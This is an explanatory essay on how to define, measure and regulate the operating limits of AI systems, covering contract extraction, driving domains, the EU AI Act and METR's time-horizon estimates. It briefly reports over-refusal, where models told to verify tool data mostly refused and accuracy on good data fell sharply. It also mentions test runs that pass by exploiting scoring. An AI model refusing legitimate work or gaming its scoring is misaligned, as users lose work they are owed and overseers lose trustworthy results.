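# Defining and detecting the operating limits of AI systems

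## What an operating limit is

An operating limit is the point past which an AI system no longer succeeds as often as its use requires. The limit is a value of some operating condition, a measurable feature of the situation in which the system works, such as the length of a document, the light falling on a camera, or the number of steps in a task. Manufacturers usually mark the limits of older machines on the machine itself, as with a crane's rated load, but people often discover an AI system's limit by exceeding it. In 2023, for example, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it invented facts and became hostile over long conversations, and Microsoft responded by capping conversation length (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

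In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI system to extract the payment term (the number of days the company has to pay an invoice) from each supplier contract. The finance department can accept one wrong term in twenty, so the system must be right at least 95% of the time. In tests, it is right on 97% of short contracts. Accuracy falls as contracts get longer and drops below 95% beyond about 60 pages, so the operating limit is about 60 pages.

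The company could easily miss this by looking only at overall accuracy. Suppose nine contracts in ten are short, and the system is right on 97% of those but only 80% of the long ones. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.3%, so the system passes even though it gets the term wrong for one long contract in five.

### The five parts of a usable limit

A limit that people can act on has five parts: a measure of success, one or more operating conditions, a required level, a degree of confidence, and an action. For example, the contract system gives the correct number of days (the measure) at least 95% of the time (the required level) on contracts of up to 60 pages (the condition), and tests support this with 90% confidence. Longer contracts go to a paralegal (the action).

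The measure needs to be defined precisely. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared six models on 24 real contracts using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong answers. On the field "Payment Term", scores ranged from 0.475 for GPT-5.4 to 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the neighbouring field "Payment Period Frequency", no model scored above 0.629. A company that asks only whether a system "handles payment terms" could mean either field.

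It also has to specify how to count a refusal. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count a system as succeeding when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That is sensible for a paralegal's workload of a few contracts a day, but a system that refused everything would then score 100%. Something close to this apparently happened in the experiments of *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), where software tools sometimes returned bad data without any error message. When the researchers told three frontier models to check the data themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% of the runs with bad data, but accuracy on good data fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused. So a report that counts refusals as successes should also give the share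 of cases the system answers.

The definition includes confidence because the true success rate can't be observed directly, only estimated from test results. Pan and colleagues add that such evidence holds only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) builds the action into the safety claim itself: the system is safe within a validated envelope, and outside it must halt, degrade or hand over to a human. Makers of automated vehicles write down the conditions they design for as an operational design domain, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that writing them down is not enough, because someone or something must also keep the vehicle within them.

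An operating limit is easiest to define for a system with one checkable output. In classical engineering, reliability is the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a set length of time, in a stated range of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not carry over directly to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. It may also encounter web pages and instructions that no designer listed, and its surroundings keep changing. People can state an operating limit only for an agent doing a particular job, and only once they have settled what counts as doing that job properly.

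### The formal statement

Write *c* for the operating conditions of a case (here, the number of pages) and *s(c)* for the probability that the system succeeds under them. The required level is *p*. The operating region is the largest set of conditions *D* for which

P( *s(c)* ≥ *p* for every *c* in *D* ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the operating limit is its boundary. The two probabilities do different work. With *p* = 0.95, the system may fail on one case in twenty. With δ = 0.10, the company accepts a one-in-ten risk of having drawn the region too wide.

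The statement follows a definition that Bolin and Lindgren (2012) developed in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models* for uses such as mapping where air pollution in northern Italy exceeded the legal limit. Their main warning is that the usual shortcut, testing each location separately and collecting the ones that pass, produces a set too large to justify the words "for every". In the contract example, suppose the company splits its contracts into six ten-page bands and shows with 90% confidence that accuracy is at least 95% in each band. If the six tests are independent, the confidence that all six claims hold together can be as low as 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A simple fix is to require about 98.3% confidence in each band, which divides the permitted 10% risk among the six.

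If accuracy never rises with length, fewer tests are needed, because a good result at 60 pages covers everything shorter. That assumption needs its own evidence. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) define a similar region, the "competence envelope", in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. It consists of the operating conditions under which reliability stays at or above a threshold *r*₀ and the system's explanations stay faithful to its computation. They propose that such regions are connected, with a boundary that moves in one direction as stress increases. They say that finding pockets of good performance cut off from the rest would refute this.

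Because *D* depends on test data, it usually stops short of the true crossing point. Accuracy might cross 95% at 66 pages while the tests support a limit of only 60. More tests would raise the supported limit. With two conditions, such as document length and scan quality, the limit becomes a curve. It could be 60 pages for clean files and perhaps 25 for bad scans.

### Whether length is the right condition

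Page count is easy to measure but may not predict where a model fails. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one important clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and asked six models to pick the original from four options. The models were right 87% of the time, and their accuracy was unrelated to the length of the contract but varied greatly with the kind of clause. Accuracy was 93.6% where the hidden clause matched the usual default and 61% for indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate individually. Fifteen of the contracts accounted for about 75% of the errors. Choosing a clause is a different task from extracting a payment term, but a 60-page limit on choosing clauses would have excluded long, ordinary contracts and admitted short, unusual ones.

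Even when errors rise with length, the cause may be something that tends to accompany length, such as amendments or poor scanning. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) sorted 93 contracts by word count into three groups of 31 and reported accuracy for each, but cautioned that these groups are descriptive and do not support attributing an error to any single property of a contract. A limit based on a stand-in for the real cause, such as length, can still be useful until the two stop occurring together, for example when a new supplier starts sending short contracts full of amendments.

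### Four causes of the same wrong answer

A clerk who finds a wrong payment term cannot tell from that one entry why it is wrong. The error has four possible causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | In the contract example | Pattern over many contracts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The system takes the notice period in a 12-page contract for the payment term | About 3 short contracts in 100 go wrong, month after month | Correct the entry; leave the system alone |
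| Routine variation | One week brings eleven errors in 200 short contracts, where six is the average | The count moves up and down around the same average | Keep counting |
| Fault | An update to the software that turns PDFs into text drops every table | Errors jump from a certain date, at every length | Undo the update and retest |
| Work beyond the limit | Page 8 of a 90-page contract sets 30 days; an amendment on page 71 makes it 60 | Errors gather in the long contracts, with the software unchanged | Send long contracts to a person, or build a better system |

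A system working as expected still makes ordinary errors, and its performance still varies. If the true accuracy is 97% and the company processes 200 short contracts a week, chance alone (sampling error) will put the weekly figure below 95% about one week in 25. In hospital quality improvement this is called common-cause variation, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to medical AI. The paper says that a system that predicts blood pressure is bound to make errors, and that these are acceptable as long as they match the manufacturer's specification, for instance that predictions fall within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. Special-cause variation is an unexpected change. Both kinds can lower measured performance, so telling them apart takes statistics.

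Faults can go unrecognized for weeks because they look like routine variation. In August 2025, three infrastructure bugs began to degrade answers from Anthropic's Claude models. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that the company's evaluations did not capture the decline. The same thing happened in the spring of 2026 with three changes to the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one bug, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and two deliberate changes, which lowered the default for how long the model reasons and instructed it to write less. "Fault" has to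 cover the deliberate changes too, since each changed the system while the users' work stayed the same.

Working beyond the limit differs from a fault because there is nothing to repair. Road vehicle standards treat the two separately. ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers what it calls functional insufficiencies, which include technical limitations that cause hazardous behaviour only in certain circumstances. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that ISO 21448 opposes treating the two as equivalent because they need different measures, and criticises the resulting need to keep two sets of paperwork consistent. The separation seems worth the extra paperwork. If a company mistakes long-contract failures for a fault, its engineers will search for a bug that does not exist. If it instead mistakes a fault in the PDF software for a limit and lowers the limit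 to 20 pages, the errors on short contracts will remain.

Some organisations already respond to problems differently depending on the cause. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team whose daily monitoring sends IT staff email alerts about technical failures, while the team reviews drift in the incoming data once a week.

### Distribution shift and labels

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it now receives. Feng and colleagues define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which means a change in how often each pairing of an input with a correct answer occurs. Suppose the company buys a construction firm whose contracts run to 100 pages. The inputs have changed, but the correct answer for any given text has not. The limit stays at 60 pages, and more of the work lies beyond it. Suppose instead that a new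 law caps payment terms at 60 days, whatever the contract says. Some texts now have a different correct answer, so the old test results no longer hold, even for ten-page contracts. Shift can also be harmless. If the new contracts are shorter, accuracy may well rise.

Shakhovska and colleagues measured a harmful case in a model they trained on messages from Telegram war-reporting channels to predict which ones users would forward heavily. For each message, the model gave a set of possible answers designed to include the correct one 90% of the time. The sets included it 93% of the time in January 2026 but only 82% of the time by May, as the news changed.

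They could measure the decline because they had labels. A label is the correct answer or known outcome for a case, and nobody can score the system's output without one. For a contract, the label might come from a lawyer who reads the document and records the term, which costs money, or from a supplier who complains about late payment, which takes months. Labels also contain mistakes. If the lawyer is wrong on 2% of contracts, independently of the system, then a system that is right 97% of the time will score about 95.1%, close to the required level.

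### Irreducible error

Some errors no model could avoid. Suppose a contract says only that payment follows Schedule B, and nobody scanned Schedule B. The best any system can do is guess the most common term. Statisticians call the resulting floor the Bayes error rate:

Bayes error = 1 − E[ max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*) ],

where *x* is the input, *y* a possible answer, and E the average over all inputs. For each input the ideal system picks the most probable answer, and it is wrong whenever the truth is something else. If 12% of long contracts lack the schedule, and the best guess is right half the time, the floor for long contracts is 6%. The required level allows 5%. No model can then meet it, and money spent on a better one will not move the limit past 60 pages.

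DataEval's *Performance Limits*, the documentation of a toolkit for checking datasets, recommends estimating this floor before building anything. One of its methods finds the examples most similar to each example and counts how often their most common label differs from that example's label. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the floor, and DataEval treats the upper bound as more useful for decisions. An upper bound above the permitted error is a warning, but only a lower bound above it shows that the requirement cannot be met. The method applies only to classification, so it does not directly cover systems that write free text.

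Here, "irreducible" error means error that no possible model could remove because the input lacks the information. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that some researchers use the term this way, while others use it for the errors of the best model of a given type. Irreducible error can still shrink if the input changes, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about measuring additional features. In the example, someone could reduce it by scanning Schedule B.

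Ignorance about untested conditions is a separate matter. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the data come from one region and the question concerns another. A single observation from the second region removes the uncertainty, which no amount of further data from the first can reduce. Real contracts are noisier, but testing a few dozen long ones might still settle how the system does at 90 pages, whereas testing another ten thousand short ones will not.

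### Fluent output past the limit

An AI system can pass its operating limit without any visible sign, whereas an overloaded crane may tilt or trip an alarm. The contract system returns "45 days" for a 90-page contract as promptly, and in the same format, as for a nine-page one. Shakhovska and colleagues call this being wrong "silently", meaning that the system keeps giving confident answers outside the conditions in which it is competent. Faults can also produce wrong answers without warning. In the bad-data experiments, frontier models with no safeguard reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the faulted runs.

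Better models fail less often, but their remaining failures are not much easier to see. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found a failure rate of 41.7% in conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and under 10% with newer models, but it still classes the vast majority of the failures as invisible. Conventional software checks are of limited help. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of failures in a working agent system and found that the best detector was a person reading the output. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks stopped 87% of the incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new kinds in advance.

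## How limits are written into requirements and rules

The company in the contract example can write its limit on one page because it chose the measure, ran the tests and employs the paralegal. Most limits involve several organisations, as when a manufacturer writes the limit, a regulator checks it and a customer works within it. The standards and laws that govern these limits mostly describe the operating conditions in detail but leave the required level of performance vague.

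### Operational design domains

The practice of writing operating limits into requirements is most developed in automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the operational design domain in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives manufacturers a common list of conditions, sorted into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion).

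Each condition then needs a range that someone can check. "Good weather" is not a range, but "rain up to 5 mm per hour" is. Part of the domain for a hypothetical motorway system might look like this:

| Condition | Permitted range | How the vehicle can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with a central barrier | Map and satellite position |
| Speed | Up to 95 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors |
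| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Light | Above 1,000 lux (daylight) | Light sensor |
| Roadworks | None | Cameras and traffic reports |

The allowed range for one condition can depend on another. If the system works in 5 mm of rain at 60 km/h but not at 95 km/h, the manufacturer has to set a lower speed limit for rain. The manufacturer also has to decide whether an unlisted condition, such as smoke, is inside or outside the operating limits.

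Regulators sometimes set outer limits within which each manufacturer defines its own operating conditions, as UN Regulation No 157 does for automated lane keeping. An operating domain can also expand. German authorities first approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for speeds up to 60 km/h, and in 2022 the company announced a version for 130 km/h.

What a vehicle must do when it leaves its domain depends on its level of automation. Under J3016, a Level 3 system asks the driver to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, without relying on a person. Both systems need advance warning, but while a map shows a motorway exit kilometres ahead, a sudden downpour may leave only seconds to respond.

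A design domain and its attached duties specify operating conditions and required actions, but not a success rate. A vehicle that failed one lane change in ten on a dry motorway at noon would still be inside its domain. The manufacturer has to state the required success rate and the test evidence elsewhere, usually in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

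In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component inside it, and asks applicants to trace one to the other. For a landing aid that uses a camera to find the runway, the operational domain might list airports, altitudes and visibility, while the operational design domain might list image brightness, blur and the apparent angle of the runway. An altimeter can confirm the altitude but can't detect whether low sun has washed out the image.

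EASA also wants the system to monitor its inputs for both range and distribution. For example, a low sun and a wet runway may each be within range even though the training images almost never showed them together.

### NIST's knowledge limits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a principle called "knowledge limits" that can apply to any AI system (NIST, 2021). Under this principle, a system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. The August 2020 draft joined the two conditions with "or" instead of "and" (Nextgov, *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'*, 2020).

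The one-word change affects when a system may answer. Suppose the contract system reports 99% confidence on a 90-page contract. The draft lets it answer because its confidence is high enough, but the final text does not, because 90 pages is outside its operating conditions. The draft would also let it answer with 55% confidence on a 12-page contract with a smudged payment clause, while the final text probably would not. The stricter version suits systems that still produce fluent answers beyond their limits. However, it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" confidence, and it helps only if the confidence score is at least somewhat related to accuracy.

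NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out a voluntary risk framework now under revision, calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The same item, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6*, limits the remaining risk to the organisation's risk tolerance, so each organisation chooses its own acceptable level of risk.

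### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its accuracy requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. That class would normally include a system that marks school exams, but probably not a tool that reads payment terms.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give its customers instructions for use. These must include the accuracy the provider found in testing, the metric used, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. They must also list circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must include performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. For the exam marker, the provider might report that the system agrees with senior examiners on 96% of typed essays of 300 to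 1,500 words, that agreement falls to 88% on handwritten scripts, and that nobody has tested it on pupils writing in a second language.

A school could learn a great deal from that entry, but not whether 88% is good enough. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, consistent throughout the system's life, but sets no figure. The Commission's *Recital 74* ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If no product on the market does better than 88% on handwriting, a provider could argue that 88% is appropriate. The school might still need 95%, in which case it would have to mark handwritten scripts by hand.

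The provider must also keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which could expose a provider that relies on a flattering overall average. The documentation must also include signed and dated test reports and a plan to evaluate performance after the system reaches the market.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public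 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation also requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards, which would give providers an agreed way to meet the requirements. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

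### Impact tolerances for financial firms

UK financial regulators already require firms to define in advance what counts as failure, though mainly with outages in mind. A firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it could tolerate. A bank might decide, for instance, that customers can go without card payments for up to two hours. The firm must then show that it can stay within each tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

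In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that a tolerance based on downtime misses the way AI systems usually fail. In Shelby's example, a lender moves into a new customer segment and its credit model becomes steadily less accurate for the new applicants. The model still scores every application on time, so the availability monitors detect no problem and the firm records no breach. Shelby proposes that firms extend the tolerance to correctness by defining beforehand how far a model can degrade before it counts as failed and triggers the fallback, even if it is still running.

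Shelby leaves the numbers to each firm. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and sets its tolerance for correctness at 500 wrong decisions beyond the usual number, the most it could correct. If accuracy falls by five percentage points, it makes 50 extra wrong decisions a day and reaches the limit in ten days. If accuracy falls by one point, it reaches the limit in 50 days. The tolerance therefore sets the longest acceptable detection delay, which is shorter when accuracy falls further.

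The lender could exhaust its tolerance before discovering the first bad loan, because borrowers take months to default. Shelby therefore relies on indirect checks, such as monitoring incoming applications for drift and running canary sets (cases with known answers) through the live system. Shelby concedes that monitoring is considerably harder when the firm rents a model from an outside provider that may change it without notice. Canary cases can help detect such a change, since a changed model may answer them differently. They would not reveal a change in the applicants, because the canary cases stay the same.

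### Required function, stated conditions, stated period

The classical definition of reliability gives requirements a standard form, with a required function, stated conditions and a stated period. In symbols, if *T* is the time of the first failure,

*R(t)* = P( *T* > *t* ), under the stated conditions.

Pan and colleagues keep this form in their September 2026 review but reinterpret each part for AI.

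A stricter definition of the required function also covers the reasoning, document retrieval and tool use that lead to an answer. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. Suppose the contract system takes "30 days" from the notice clause instead of the payment clause, and the payment term is also 30 days. The company pays that invoice correctly, but the same mistake will cost it money when the two clauses differ. The stricter definition is useful in testing but hard to apply because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a model may produce its stated reasoning after it has reached its answer. A requirement is easier to enforce if it specifies something checkable, such as the page the system took its answer from.

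The stated period often has to be expressed as an amount of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's records of disengagements, when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies they studied, 224 compared with Zoox's 58, but it had only 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with Zoox's 0.593. At a constant rate λ per 1,000 miles, the chance of driving 1,000 miles without a disengagement is e^(−λ), or about 92% for Waymo and 55% for Zoox. The records omit dangerous driving when nobody takes over. For an AI agent, the equivalent of miles could be hours spent on tasks or the number of calls to software tools.

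The stated conditions have to cover the system's configuration as well as its surroundings. Pan and colleagues say the company must record any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. The 60-page limit would then apply only to one version of the model working with one version of the PDF software. Pan and colleagues recommend writing all this down in a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. The case would also include the definition of failure, the monitoring and the events that would require new evidence.

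### Deriving a required level from costs

The finance department still needs a reason to demand 95% rather than 90% or 99%. The company can work out a figure by comparing the cost of trusting the system with the cost of sending the contract to the paralegal.

Let *L* be the average loss from a wrong payment term, *r* the cost of the paralegal's time, *d* the cost of the delay, and *h* the paralegal's own error rate. A system with success rate *s* costs (1 − *s*)*L* per contract in errors, ignoring the small cost of running it. The paralegal costs *r* + *d* + *hL*. The system is the cheaper choice when *s* is at least

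*p* = 1 − (*r* + *d* + *hL*) / *L*.

Suppose a wrong term costs $400 on average, the paralegal's time costs $15 and the delay $3, and the paralegal gets one contract in 200 wrong. Using the paralegal then costs 15 + 3 + 0.005 × 400 = $20 per contract. A system with an error rate of 20/400, or 5%, would cost the same, so the system must be right at least 95% of the time. This comparison applies separately to each contract length.

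The required level rises to 98.6% if a wrong term costs $2,000, and falls to 90% if the paralegal has a backlog and delay costs $23. The company should decide on the cost figures before testing, or it will be tempted to adjust them until the system passes.

The average loss is the easiest figure to get wrong. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and warn that most AI agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 out of every 100 wrong terms cost $100 each and the other one costs $30,100, so the average is still $400. If the company estimates the average from 50 past errors, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is an expensive one. It would then estimate the loss at $100 and accept a system that is right only 81.5% of the time.

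Some organisations reject this kind of trade. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card for UK defence project teams, says an AI system that replaces people or established methods must be at least as reliable as they were. The contract system would then have to match the paralegal's 99.5%, however much money it saved. The cost method is reasonable when the company that saves the money also pays for the mistakes. It is much harder to defend when the mistakes harm someone else, such as a small supplier waiting to be paid, unless *L* includes their loss.

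### Failures inside the written domain

A written operating domain can be precise and still not match the conditions in which a learned component works. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 safety conference, Ryan and McDermid object that the approach comes from physical parts. Engineers build a part to work within a temperature range, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range. A learned component works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it succeeds may not follow the categories people use. Fog and rain make driving hard for people but may not cause a vision model the same trouble, while one image-recognition model identified street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid conclude that relying too heavily on the human description of the domain gives false confidence.

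They also cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car was driving in dry weather on an established test route when a woman crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The system kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time. A check on weather and location would not have detected a problem. But the case only partly supports the objection. US accident investigators found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and a fuller list of road users could have prompted someone to test for them. Ryan and McDermid respond to such points by arguing that longer lists and more test cases will at best "plug a few more holes".

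Their alternative is to examine the trained model to find where it actually works, then use the gaps to design safeguards and better detectors. They are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining could change the result. Such gaps do exist, though. In the experiment with hidden contract clauses, accuracy depended on the kind of clause, not on the length of the contract.

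Even so, the written domain has uses that a map of the model's behaviour cannot serve alone. Manufacturers use it to decide what to test, drivers use it to know when to take over, and a court or customer can hold the manufacturer to it. A buyer can agree to "motorways in daylight", but not to a region in a space of millions of numbers. Ryan and McDermid keep the human description as the starting point for design, but object to stopping there.

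A domain can still be valid if the system sometimes fails inside it, because a required level of 95% allows one failure in twenty. But if the failures cluster under a condition that nobody wrote down, the domain extends beyond the competence envelope, the region in which the system is measurably reliable. The manufacturer should then add the condition or narrow a range. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a cluster that the provider discovers would also be a known circumstance affecting accuracy, which belongs in the instructions for use.

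## Measuring the point at which success falls below a required rate

Once a company has set a required level, it has to find where the system's success rate drops below it. One of the best-documented methods comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. The time horizon is an operating limit with one operating condition, task length. METR's headline figures use a required level of 50%.

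A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone, but an agent that completes such a task is typically several times faster than the expert.

### From human times to a curve

METR first times how long people take to do each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

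*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The people it times are also new to each project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

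Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six independent times on each test task. Eight runs per task was typical in an analysis METR published in March 2026. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring, and check that the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough.

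Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

*s(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When β = 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. If an agent had a constant chance of failing at each step, the curve would have a different shape.

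The fitting program finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. To give less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, it divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. Sixteen variations on one problem therefore count as four tasks.

### Reading off the limit at other rates

Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the agent succeeds at any chosen rate *p*:

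*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The table applies this to two hypothetical agents, each with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required level | Limit if β = 1 | Limit if β = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes | Under 4 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 12 seconds |

A chart of 50% horizons would show both agents at the same height, although at a 95% success rate one can complete tasks ten times as long as the other. Real agents can have slopes as shallow as the one in the right-hand column. In the March 2026 analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

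METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

To show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, an agent would have to pass 299 independent tasks without a failure, but METR's suite had only 228 tasks of all lengths. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a bug, a perfect agent would score 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but calculating them from that trend would also require a starting value, which is missing. The values in the bottom rows of the table are extrapolated from a curve, not measured.

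### How far the analysis moves the answer

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on its modelling choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. The model could complete most of the tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate its curve.

On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its fitting program. The program had used regularisation, a penalty on β² that discourages extreme values, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

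Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and the curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

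METR also tried other curves. One version capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on tasks of any length. Others used curves with thicker tails, borrowed a formula from survival analysis, or averaged nearby results without any formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. METR compared the methods by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models, which suggests that there were too few data to estimate a separate slope for each. That would make a 95% limit unreliable, because it depends heavily on the slope.

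The choice of tasks mattered too. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. The drop came almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, the model passed 86% to 100% of its runs, while its predecessor had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that a handful of tasks can have a large effect.

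| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes set to "passed" | About 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The noise adjustment deals with errors in the human times. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times tend to be too long, because some come from tasks where somebody happened to be slow or guessed high. An agent that passes a task recorded as 20 hours may therefore have passed one that really takes 12.

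To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

Other corrections raise the estimated horizons. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, so the time for a hard task comes only from the people who finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that including uncertainty about the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models similarly shifts the whole trend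 up or down without changing its slope much, so the chart is better evidence of how fast agents improve than of what a particular agent can do today.

METR considers the limited selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws new samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The central estimate is 12 hours, but an operating limit has to hold with stated confidence, so a careful user would start from the lower end of the interval. The tests support a claim that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of about five hours.

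### Whether human time measures difficulty

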